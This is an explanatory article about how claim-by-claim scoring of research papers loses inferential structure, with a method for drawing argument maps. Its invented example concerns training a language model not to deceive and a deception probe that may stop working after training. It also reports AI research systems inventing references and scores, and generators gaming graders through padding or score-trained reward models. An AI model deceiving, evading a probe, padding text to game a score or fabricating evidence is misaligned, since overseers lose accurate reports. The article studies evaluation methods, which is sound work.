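# Losing inferential structure when research arguments are split into atomic claims

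## Claim lists, arguments and the unsupported conclusion

Claim-by-claim evaluation grades a long text by rewriting it as short statements, checking each one separately and reporting the share that hold up. The grader can be a person or a language model. Researchers developed the method to measure how often language models get facts wrong, and some now use it on scientific writing. It suits texts that are little more than collections of facts. A research paper also makes an argument, offering some claims as reasons for others in order to establish its main conclusion. Splitting the paper into separate statements removes the links between them, so a paper can earn a high grade for accurate facts that do not support its conclusion.

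This problem has practical importance in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI systems already write some alignment research, and often no experiment can settle whether its conclusions are right. Human experts then have to grade the work, and developers may later use those grades to train the systems that write it.

### Computing a list score

An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information, so that a grader can check it separately. A claim list is a text rewritten as a set of atomic claims, with no record of how they depend on one another. The list score is the share of its claims that the grader judges true or supported.

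The method in its best-known form comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who built it for biographies written by language models. They wanted a unit smaller than the sentence. An average sentence from ChatGPT held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported information with unsupported, so a single verdict on a whole sentence was either too harsh or too vague. Their procedure starts with a request to a model for a person's biography. A second language model makes a first split of the answer into atomic claims, which human annotators revise. Other annotators then look for each claim in the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a text *y* the score is

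$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[K\text{ supports }a]$$

where *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of atomic claims in the text, *K* is the source that the annotators consult, and the bracket equals 1 if *K* supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the requests that it answers.

One of their examples is a sentence that names three television programmes in which the performer Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared. It splits into eight atomic claims. Annotators found support for four, including her appearance in one of the programmes, but not for her appearances in the other two. They labelled the remaining two claims, that those other programmes are television shows, "irrelevant", because they have no bearing on Garcia if she was never in them. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator of the published scores, so this sentence scores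 4/8, or 0.5. The "irrelevant" label is almost the only place where the procedure accounts for one claim depending on another.

In 2023, Min and colleagues tested three systems on biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version in which a language model judges each claim using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

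Min and colleagues chose biographies deliberately. They state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Dates of birth and lists of films checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Min and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to text about scientific findings, with the scientific literature as the source, but warn against using it where facts are "nuanced, open-ended, and debatable". For a research paper, the assumption of equal weight is the hardest to defend, because the main conclusion counts as much as a remark in the introduction.

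Later work has mostly improved the splitting and the checking. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two successors: SAFE, which goes beyond biographies and rewrites vague references before checking a claim, and VeriScore, which drops the assumption that every atomic claim can be verified. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that a text's score depends partly on the method used to split it.

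Similar checks have been applied to scientific writing. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, a language model checks, sentence by sentence, whether quotations from the cited works fully support each claim. If only the title of a cited work is available, a title that looks relevant counts as support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses a finer scale for computer science papers. A language model compares each claim with a sheet of the paper's own methods and results, and labels it supported, overstated, contradicted, a matter of interpretation, or not covered. The instructions in *FactReview* (2026), an automated reviewing system, also require a note on whether each claim is central to the paper's contribution. The "overstated" label goes beyond FActScore by comparing a claim's scope with its evidence, and the note on centrality does so by not treating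 all claims as equally important.

### Premises, steps and conclusions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Premises and conclusions are both claims, and a step is the move from a set of premises to the conclusion they are supposed to support. Most papers contain several steps in a row, and the conclusion of one serves as a premise of the next.

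A step is valid if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid argument with two false premises: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. It also gives an invalid argument: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, therefore John Paul II is a pope. The encyclopedia counts all three sentences as true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gardener could live at the Vatican too. A claim list made from this argument would score three out of three despite the invalid step.

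A bad argument can have a true conclusion. The flaw means this argument gives no reason to believe that John Paul II was a pope, but it doesn't show that he wasn't one.

A valid deductive step guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, but most steps in an empirical paper only make the conclusion more probable. An inductive step goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when researchers expect a drug that helped patients in a trial to help others. An abductive step goes from facts to the best explanation for them, as when a prosecutor argues from the evidence that the accused is guilty. In both, the conclusion goes beyond the premises, so it can be false even when every premise is true.

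Adding a premise never makes a valid deductive argument invalid, but it can ruin an inductive or abductive one. The prosecutor's evidence, for example, can all be true and still fail to show guilt once we learn that the accused has a twin. A rater therefore can't just check whether the steps in a research paper are valid, since nearly all of them, good and bad, would fail. The rater has to judge how much support the premises give, which depends partly on facts that aren't in the paper.

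An argument map is a diagram of an argument in which the boxes are claims and the arrows are steps. A claim is a crux for a rater if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main conclusion. A crux between two raters is the claim their disagreement depends on.

### Why experts rate AI-written alignment research

AI systems can already carry out some alignment research from start to finish. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote a short paper on each method and used it to train a small model. For deception, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The researchers used public benchmarks to determine which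 methods worked, so no expert had to rate them.

Many questions in alignment have no such benchmark. Developers want to know whether a highly capable system will act harmfully once people rely on it, but they cannot find out by giving it the opportunity. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers must instead use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply for the system they care about. There is no agreed way to check that judgement, and reasonable experts differ over it. Bowkis and colleagues worry that mistakes in it will go unnoticed when AI systems do the research.

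AI safety has no clear measure of a good research proposal, so Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, recruited ten researchers in the field to score 135 AI-written ones. Such ratings can also become a reward, the number that training pushes an AI model to increase. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to write plans for alignment experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on its grades raised them by 18 points, but this took on the order of 100,000 graded samples, far more than a panel of people could supply.

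Ye and Benton therefore trained a cheaper model to grade as the expert did. Training it on the expert's full written assessments produced the same improvement with a tenth of the expert's samples. In a parallel experiment on short stories, a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 training steps. The writing model's stories scored well with the grader while the expert's opinion of them fell. The expert was an AI model throughout, so these results do not show how well human ratings would work. They do suggest that a grader learns more from reasons than from a score alone, and rating particular claims is one way to record reasons.

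Claim-by-claim rating is also attractive because it replaces one large question, whether a paper is any good, with many small ones that a rater can answer with some confidence. Bowkis and colleagues see promise in dividing hard judgements this way, provided that people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, which remains an open question for alignment research. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected expert ratings of arguments on topics such as ethics and AI safety. They hold that experts disagree less when rating an argument about utilitarianism than when judging whether utilitarianism is correct, and that rating separate qualities is sometimes easier than giving one overall verdict. But they also hold that an argument is easier to rate in the context of the position it addresses, and a claim list removes that context.

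Small questions also show where people disagree. When two of the researchers in *TASTE* compared the same pair of proposals, their overall scores at first favoured the same one only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The scores didn't show why, so Baig and colleagues had to record the researchers' discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, in 9% someone did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 23% the researchers held different expectations about the world, such as how widely a technique would work. Ratings of single claims might have exposed some of these differences immediately. The annotators in *FActScore* agreed on 88% to 96% of their labels, though their task, looking things up in Wikipedia, was much easier.

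The third attraction of claim lists is that they make errors easy to locate. An author who learns that the fourth claim is false knows what to fix, while one who learns only that the paper deserves 3 out of 5 does not. A training process could likewise, in principle, lower the reward for only the faulty passage. But a claim list can't be used to locate a faulty inference in this way, because it has no entries for inferences.

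### An invented paper

The following paper is invented. It reports an experiment on a language model that sometimes deceives its users and on a training method, M, meant to stop the deception. Part of its evidence comes from a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and signals when it finds a pattern associated with deception. The list below splits the paper into atomic claims.

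| Label | Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| B1 to B6 | Six statements of background, all true | Yes, all six |
| P1 | The model deceives on 30% of 500 test prompts. | Yes |
| P2 | After training with M, it deceives on 4% of them. | Yes |
| P3 | A probe for deception was 95% accurate on the untrained model. | Yes |
| P4 | The probe fires on 3% of the trained model's answers. | Yes |
| I | M reduces deception on the test prompts. | Yes |
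| C | M removes the disposition to deceive. | No |

The argument for the main conclusion, C, has two steps. The first goes from P1 and P2 to I. Deception on the test prompts fell from 150 cases to 20, and if nothing else about the test changed, M caused the drop. The second step goes from I, P3 and P4 to C. It is abductive, since it treats the loss of a disposition as the best explanation for fewer deceptive answers and little or no signal from the probe.

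The results have other explanations. The model may have learned to behave well on prompts that resemble the test and may still deceive elsewhere. The probe's accuracy was measured on the model before training with M, and that training could have altered the patterns the probe reads. If so, the probe's failure to detect deception afterwards is weak evidence that the deception is gone. The 20 remaining cases are also hard to reconcile with the word "removes". C may still be true, but the paper doesn't rule out these possibilities.

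Chen and colleagues had more evidence for their claim about deception. They tested their method on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, in long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on a model four and a half times larger. Even so, they claimed only to have reduced deception, not to have removed a disposition. The invented paper makes the larger claim without any evidence of that kind. Two raters could accept P1 to P4 and still disagree about C if one expects good behaviour on the 500 prompts to carry over to new situations and the other does not.

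Eleven of the twelve claims are supported, so the list score is 11/12, or 0.92. The paper would get the same score if C were well established and one of the six background statements were wrong. A grader using the finer scale from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* would probably mark C as overstated, which describes the fault better. But as long as the final score is the share of claims that are supported, C still lowers it by one twelfth.

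## What is lost when an argument becomes a list of claims

Turning a research paper into a list of claims loses at least seven kinds of information that a reader needs to judge the paper's argument.

### Seven losses

The most obvious loss is the step itself. The invented paper argues, in part:

> The probe fires on only 3% of the trained model's answers.  
> So M has removed the disposition to deceive.

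Because the list has no entry for the inference marked by "so", a grader can mark the conclusion unsupported but can't record which step failed or why. The verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to the argument. Suppose another team later shows, with better experiments, that M does remove the disposition. A grader who knows this marks C true, and the paper scores 12/12 even though its bad step is unchanged.

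A list also hides whether premises work together or separately.

> P1: The model deceives on 30% of 500 test prompts.  
> P2: After training with M, it deceives on 4% of them.

These premises give joint support to the claim that M reduces deception, because neither is a reason to believe it without the other. The test results and the probe results give separate support to C, because each alone would be some reason to believe it. If P2 were false, the argument for I would fail, but if P4 were false, C would still have whatever support the test prompts give it. In the list, either error counts as one false claim out of twelve.

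Authors sometimes state a claim only for the sake of argument.

If the trained model still deceives as often as before, the probe should fire on far more than 3% of its answers.

Splitting this passage can produce the atomic claim "The trained model still deceives as often as before", which the author denies and a grader would mark false. The usual procedure makes this mistake more likely. FActScore processes a text sentence by sentence, prompting a language model for "independent facts" (Wanner and colleagues reproduce the prompt). A splitter that takes each sentence separately can easily miss that "suppose" in one sentence also applies to the sentences after it. It can also record an objection as the author's own claim when the author stated it in order to answer it.

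An undercutter is a reason to doubt a step that leaves its premises standing and does not show its conclusion false.

> The probe fires on 3% of the trained model's answers.  
> Training with M may have altered the patterns that the probe reads.

The second statement weakens the inference from the probe's negative result to C, without disputing the first statement or showing that the model still deceives. A claim list has no entry for that inference, so a critic has nowhere to record the objection. If the author admits the problem in the paper, the admission is added to the list as another true claim, and the score rises from 11/12 to 12/13 even though readers now have more reason to doubt the conclusion.

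Order can matter too.

> The team chose the 500 test prompts.  
> The team trained the model with M.

If events happened in this order, the test is reasonably fair. If the team trained the model first, they could have picked prompts on which M already worked, and the fall from 30% to 4% would mean much less. Both statements are true in either case. A list's score is a share of its claims, so reordering them doesn't change it.

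Hedges and limits of scope are easy to lose because splitters aim for short statements.

> M probably reduces deception on prompts like those in the test.  
> M reduces deception.

Shortening the first statement to the second can hurt a careful author by making a modest claim look too strong. It can also help a careless author by hiding an overreach. If the paper concludes that M works everywhere, the list no longer shows that this conclusion goes beyond the limited evidence.

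The last loss is importance.

> Some language models deceive their users.  
> M removes the disposition to deceive.

The first statement is background and the second is the main conclusion, but each counts for 1/*n* of the score in a list of *n* claims. The conclusion therefore counts for less in a paper with more claims.

### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested what happens when a text reports every event correctly but in the wrong order. In their opening example, a true account and a false one contain the same events. In the true account, Mike's violence comes before he and Amy break up and before she goes out with another man, John. The false account puts the outing first, which suggests that it provoked the violence.

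The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 pairs of a source text and a correct summary. The source is a television episode transcript in 666 pairs and a literary text in 637. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. For each pair, the language model gpt-4o-mini broke the summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and gpt-4o-mini then wrote a new summary from it, adding one event at a time as though each had happened after the previous one.

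Zheng and colleagues controlled the difficulty by counting inversions, which are pairs of events that stand in the wrong order relative to each other. For *n* events, the degree of shuffling is

$$D=\frac{\text{number of inversions}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where the denominator is the number of pairs. A value of 0 means the original order and 1 a complete reversal. With five events there are ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives *D* = 0.1. The benchmark has one false summary per source at each of four levels: easy (0.80 to 0.90), medium (0.55 to 0.65), hard (0.30 to 0.40) and extreme (0.05 to 0.15). The extreme summaries are the hardest to detect because they are closest to the truth. Two annotators checked 200 of the false summaries. Depending on the level, they judged that 98% to 100% kept the events intact and that 96% to 100% nevertheless changed the meaning.

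A good evaluator should give correct summaries higher scores than false ones. AUC-ROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary outscores a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. An evaluator that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The table gives the results for FActScore, for AlignScore (which checks whole sentences instead of atomic claims), for gpt-4o-mini judging the entire summary at once, and for DoveScore, the fix that Zheng and colleagues propose.

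| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| gpt-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performs at chance. The same model does clearly better when it reads the whole text, though 64.23% is still poor. The whole-text scores fall across the levels as the false order approaches the true one, as one would expect if the model picks up some of the order. FActScore and AlignScore both stay flat, so AlignScore's small advantage over chance probably comes from something other than the order of events.

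DoveScore still splits the text into claims, but it separates descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", from events. It checks every claim against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is

$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

where *S<sub>E</sub>* and *S<sub>D</sub>* are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, *S<sub>O</sub>* is 1 minus the degree of shuffling, and *α* is the share of all claims that are events. Take a summary with six events and four descriptions, all correct, in which half the pairs of events are in the wrong order. Its list score is 1. Its DoveScore is 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7.

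The repair scores 14.8 points higher than FActScore, but only about one point higher than the same model reading the whole text, and it does slightly worse on the extreme summaries. Its advantage over whole-text reading is therefore mostly that it shows where an error is.

These tests used gpt-4o-mini, along with Qwen-3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the leading models of 2026. Within the Qwen-3 family, the whole-text average rose from 50.90% for the smallest model to 63.49% for the largest, so current models might do considerably better. A stronger model would help FActScore much less, because even a perfect checker of single claims would find that every event in a false summary really happened.

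The same reasoning applies to research papers. Any method that judges claims one at a time and then counts them must give the same score to two texts with the same claims, even if the texts connect those claims differently. The figures can't be applied to research papers, because language models wrote the false summaries specifically to mislead. The results also don't show how often research papers mislead in a similar way.

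DoveScore doesn't work well for arguments either. It needs a source that fixes the correct order, as a story does. An argument usually doesn't fix one, because an author can state the conclusion first or last without changing the reasoning. The invented paper reports its events in the right order, so *S<sub>O</sub>* is 1. The formula then reduces to the share of correct claims, and the paper gets 11/12 as before.

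### Cutting and padding

Wanner and colleagues measured how much a score computed from a list of claims depends on how the text is split. They used seven methods to split the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%.

Most of that spread in scores comes from one method, which relies on a grammatical parser. The original sentences did not support 14% of the claims it produced, and it reversed the ranking of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The other six methods gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though some produced twice as many claims as others. For biographies, then, the choice among competent splitters changes the average only modestly.

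How finely a text is split may matter more for an argument than for a biography. In a biography, true and false statements tend to split into similar numbers of claims. In a research paper, the evidence often fills many detailed sentences and the main conclusion only one, so finer splitting produces more claims about the evidence but leaves the conclusion as a single claim. Splitting each of P1 to P4 into two claims raises the invented paper's score from 0.92 to 15/16, or 0.94. Wanner and colleagues prefer methods that extract more claims, provided that the original sentence supports them. This makes sense for locating factual errors, but it would further reduce the weight of a paper's conclusion.

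Adding true but trivial claims has a larger effect. In *CORE*, for example, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that a language model's ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%, while a text that only repeated in different words that he plays football professionally scored 100%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained models to write biographies that state the obvious or repeat themselves. Before this training, biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 54.0% on FActScore. Training the model to state the obvious raised its score to 83.0%, and training it to repeat itself raised the score to 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% by stating the obvious. In another test, they made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added sentences from the trained models. With enough of this padding, the corrupted biographies outscored the originals.

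Their repair, Core, filters the claims before anyone checks them. It starts from a set *H* of statements that hold for almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim *c* the weight

$$w(c)=-\log P(c\mid H)$$

A claim with a 99% probability given *H* has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a 1% probability has a weight of about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no claim in the set entails another. With Core, Mistral's original biographies score 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies fall to 0.68%.

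Core would help less with a research paper. Adding eighteen true background claims would raise the invented paper's score to 29/30, or 0.97, without changing its argument. Core would remove claims that repeat each other or that hold for almost any paper on the subject, but it would keep all eighteen if they were distinct, informative facts about earlier research. This is because its weights measure how surprising a claim is, not whether the conclusion depends on it. Core could even damage an argument, because when a single premise entails a conclusion, it treats the two as redundant and keeps only one.

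### What checking claims against records can catch

Claim lists are useful for research papers as well as biographies, because even flawless reasoning cannot support a conclusion if its premises are invented. Several audits published in 2026 show how often papers written by AI systems contain invented premises.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, written by five AI research systems, including their own. They reran each paper's code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every cited work, and compared the description of the method with the code. For each of the other four systems, they could test the reported score in 12 papers and reproduced it in 5 to 11 of them. In the worst case, 42 of 201 references did not exist.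 The description of the method matched the code in 3 to 12 of each system's 15 papers.

One paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scale runs from 0 to 1. It had replaced the benchmark's measure with its own, compared its method with a baseline on that measure, and drawn reasonable conclusions. Meng and colleagues note that a reviewer who judged only the narrative would have found nothing wrong. The submitted code crashed when they ran it. A rater who examined only the steps of the argument would probably have missed the problem, but checking the score against the benchmark's scale exposed it.

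None of the audit's four checks tests the reasoning behind a paper's conclusions, including the main one. The audit is based on Chain-of-Evidence, a proposed standard for verifiable research that requires every claim to trace back to a recorded source. The standard covers citations, numbers, methods and conclusions, and it requires conclusions to follow from other claims by verifiable reasoning. Meng and colleagues list checking conclusions as an open problem, though their own system does use a language model to look for exaggerated claims and contradictions while drafting a paper.

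The results suggest that the missing check matters. ScientistOne's papers nearly passed the audit, with no invented references, all 12 scores reproduced and 14 of 15 methods matching the code. Yet an automated reviewer gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness and accepted 6 of 15. Across all the systems, its most frequent criticisms were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that used a stand-in for real performance. Both concern how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The rejected ScientistOne papers also tended to contain exaggerated descriptions, such as "near-optimal", that the system's claim checker had not flagged. An AI reviewer is weaker evidence than a panel of experts, but the audit doesn't test for the kinds of fault this one reported.

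Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, come closer to checking the inferential step. They audited claims made by their system, XCIENTIST, and by three other systems on three research tasks. They define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. Some of their checks compare a design idea with the literature cited for it, and others compare a described method with the code that ran. A further set tests whether the completed experiments support a claim's scope, its certainty and the cause it gives for a result. This set would flag a paper that credited an improvement to one component without testing that component separately.

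XCIENTIST's rate of claim drift ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, depending on the task and the kind of check. These rates count both confirmed mismatches and claims that the auditors could not verify. Of the 362 XCIENTIST records, 3 were confirmed mismatches and 26 were unverifiable. On the checks of claims against experiments, the other systems' rates ranged from 10.0% to 50.0%, also mostly because of missing records. Of their 171 claims, 52 were unverifiable and 6 were confirmed mismatches. XCIENTIST did better on these checks mainly because it kept better records.

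The automated labels are uncertain. When people reviewed 20 selected records with access to additional evidence, they kept 14 of the labels. In five of the remaining cases, they found evidence supporting a claim that had been labeled unverifiable.

Judging scope and certainty tests part of the step from evidence to conclusion, and such an audit should flag C in the invented paper. But Wang and colleagues judge each claim separately against its records, and their rate is the share of claims that fail. Like a list score, it counts a failure in the main conclusion no more than one in a minor finding. They also acknowledge that the system depends on choosing adequate comparisons.

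The research system in *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) makes a similar check in three stages. First, a reviewing model inspects the evaluation code and results for problems such as invented numbers or claims that go beyond the datasets tested. Next, each experimental claim is judged supported, partially supported or invalidated. Finally, a new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the manuscript's numbers with the raw files and looks again for exaggerated scope. A separate checker examines mathematical proofs.

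ARIS preserves one dependency that an ordinary list of claims would lose. If its first stage finds a serious problem with an experiment, the second stage cannot mark a claim based on that experiment as fully supported until someone resolves the problem. The resulting record links each claim to its evidence, and so covers the step from a result to a finding. For empirical papers, Yang and colleagues do not describe a similar record of how several findings combine to support a main conclusion.

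### Repairs that keep the list

Some researchers have tried to restore lost context while keeping the list, by rewriting each claim so that a grader can understand it alone. SAFE does this for vague references. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), Molecular Facts and DnDScore add just enough detail to identify the person or thing in question, and VeriScore keeps details of time and place. Such rewriting prevents a grader from checking a claim about the wrong person, but it doesn't record whether the author offered the claim as a premise, a conclusion or an objection to be answered. It can also introduce errors, and *TriQua* reports that VeriScore sometimes added information that wasn't in the original text.

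The TriQua method keeps the conditions on a claim attached to it as separate qualifiers. For the statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the population is the core claim, the year and the exclusion are qualifiers, and each of the three counts as one unit. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3, whereas a method that treats it as a single claim would give it 0. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, a slightly smaller difference than VeriScore's.

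This largely repairs the loss of hedges and scope. In the invented paper, "on the test prompts" would stay attached to the claim that M reduces deception. But partial credit can be too generous to a research paper. If an author claims that M reduces deception in every setting and has evidence only for the test prompts, the statement earns half credit because the core claim is correct and only the qualifier is wrong, even though that qualifier may be the paper's central fault. TriQua also allows qualifiers that state a cause, but a qualifier can modify only its own core claim, so it can't represent a chain in which one conclusion becomes a premise for the next.

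Splitting may not help when the text is short. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on brief claims that came with the relevant evidence. With their main model, judging each claim whole gave the best overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections), 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With a smaller model, the gap between whole claims and TriQua widened to about four points. These were factual claims, not research arguments, but they show that splitting can reduce performance even where there is little structure to lose.

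Another repair is to test the list before anyone uses it. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) trained a model to judge whether each piece of a split follows from the original text, whether the pieces avoid overlapping, and whether together they entail the original. The last property, completeness, seems to test directly for lost structure, because if the pieces don't entail the original, something is missing.

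In practice the test is unlikely to detect a missing step. Huang built the training data from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain few arguments. To make examples of complete splits, Huang shuffled the pieces and paired them with the original text, which trains the model to ignore their order. The model was 99% accurate on similar data but only 72% on MultiNLI, a general collection of entailment questions, where the existing models it was compared with scored between 81% and 94%.

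The invented paper's claim list would fail a stricter completeness test. The paper presents P1 and P2 as reasons for I, but the twelve entries together don't entail that it does. To pass, the list would need an extra entry such as "P1 and P2 together are the paper's reasons for I", and similar entries for the other steps. These entries would record how the claims depend on one another, which is the information an argument map contains.

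## How to draw the argument map of a paper

A mapper starts from the paper's main conclusion and works backwards to the claims that the paper presents without further argument. This keeps the map small, because a claim gets a box only if it supports something already on the map. A mapper who starts at the first page has to decide how to handle each sentence before knowing its role in the argument.

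### The procedure, applied to the invented paper

The mapper begins by writing down the main conclusion at the strength the paper gives it. In the invented paper, this is C, that M removes the disposition to deceive. The evidence would support "M makes the model more honest" much better, but that is not the paper's conclusion. Authors often state a conclusion more firmly in the abstract than in the discussion. The mapper should usually map the abstract's version, since that is what most readers take away, and should note the mismatch beside it.

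Next, the mapper looks for the reasons the paper gives for C. It gives two, that M reduces deception on the test prompts (I) and that a probe that was accurate before training rarely fires afterwards (P3 and P4). The mapper then looks for the reasons given for each of these. I rests on P1 and P2, the rates of deception before and after training. The map stops at P1 to P4 because they are measurements for which the paper gives no further argument. They could still be false, but checking them requires the data.

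The mapper then marks joint and separate support by supposing that one premise is false and checking whether the other still gives any reason to believe the conclusion. Neither P1 nor P2 supports I without the other, so they share one arrow to I. P3 and P4 also share an arrow, because a quiet probe is evidence only if the probe can detect deception. The test results and the probe results support C separately, so what reads in the paper as a single step from I, P3 and P4 to C becomes two steps on the map, one from I and one from P3 and P4 together.

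The mapper next adds bridge premises. For each arrow, the mapper imagines a reader who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, and asks what that reader must believe. In the invented paper, that reader might believe that the model behaves well only on prompts like those in the test, or that training altered the patterns the probe reads. The argument needs a premise to counter each belief. U1 states that low deception on the test prompts shows a changed disposition, and U2 states that the probe still reads deception after training. A dashed outline or some other mark should show that the mapper supplied these two claims.

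The remaining claims, B1 to B6, are true and help a reader understand the problem, but the argument for C would be no weaker without them, so they connect to nothing. It is better to list them beside the map than to delete them, in case someone finds that one of them supports part of the argument. For example, if B4 reported that similar probes had kept working after similar training, it would support U2.

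| Line of support | Stated premises | Bridge premise | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P1 and P2, jointly | none written in | I |
| A | I | U1 | C |
| B | P3 and P4, jointly | U2 | C |
| none | B1 to B6 | none | nothing |

Finally, the mapper shows the map to the author or to a second mapper. The author can say whether they really rely on U1, and a second mapper can catch misreadings. In *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers*, Mainen (2026) mapped ten papers for the journal eLife and at first could not tell whether one claim about a brain region was supported by an analysis or was only an inference from the discussion. A second extraction, from a different file of the same paper, showed that the analysis was reported in full.

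### What Toulmin's scheme adds

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a widely used way of laying out a single step in an argument. In one of his examples, the claim is that a man called Harry is a British subject, and the data, the facts offered for it, are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that permits the step, here that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The scheme also includes backing for the warrant, here the relevant statutes. A qualifier such as "presumably" gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal names conditions under which the rule would not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

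A bridge premise plays much the same role as a warrant, but a warrant is a general rule. Looking for the rule behind a bridge premise makes it easier to see what would support the premise. U1, for example, concerns one model and one set of prompts. The rule behind it would be something like "when a model largely stops deceiving on a broad test, its disposition to deceive has usually changed". An obvious form of backing would be a check of whether this rule holds in other models, but the invented paper doesn't report one.

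Qualifiers and rebuttals also give the mapper a place to put material that a claim list loses. The claim that M "removes" the disposition has no qualifier, even though the evidence includes 20 deceptive answers. The rebuttal to line A would be an undercutter: "unless the model has learned to recognise prompts of this sort".

Toulmin's scheme is less useful for the paper as a whole, because it describes one step and has no special way to show whether several pieces of data support a claim jointly or separately. It can also be hard to tell which part a sentence plays. For example, P3, the probe's accuracy before training, could count as data or as backing for the rule that the probe's signal tracks deception. This hardly matters for a rater as long as the claim is on the map with the right arrow, so the mapper can keep plain boxes and arrows and use Toulmin's parts as questions to ask about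 each step.

### How finely to cut and how much to supply

Mappers have to choose how much to put in a box. Mainen put one analysis in each, with one result and one source of data, which usually meant one panel of a figure. This gave 173 claims for the ten papers, with 14 to 22 per paper. Mainen considers a whole paper too large a unit, since one figure may be reproducible and another not. He considers a single statistical test too small, since it loses the context that gives it meaning.

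That unit suits someone who wants to rerun analyses. For judging an argument, it is more useful to split a claim when a rater could reasonably accept one part and reject the other, or when the parts support different things. P1 and P2 could share a box for the claim that deception fell from 30% to 4%, but separate boxes are better because an error might affect only one of the two measurements. Splitting P1 again, into the number of prompts and the number of deceptive answers, would add little but also do little harm, because the extra boxes, unlike extra entries in a claim list, join an existing arrow and leave the route to C unchanged.

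Deciding which bridge premises to write in is harder, because every step relies on countless assumptions. The step from P1 and P2 to I relies on the assumption, among others, that whoever judged the answers used the same standard before and after training. A map that listed every assumption would be unreadable, so the mapper should write in those that an informed reader might seriously doubt. If one team had judged the answers before training and another afterwards, the assumption about standards would belong on the map.

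A bridge premise needs charitable wording, since the mapper is attributing to the authors something they did not write. A hostile mapper could turn U1 into "any model that deceives less on any test has lost the disposition to deceive", which is plainly false and which the authors don't need. That wording would make the paper look worse than it is. A sensible standard is the least that the authors must believe to take the step, in words they would accept as their own.

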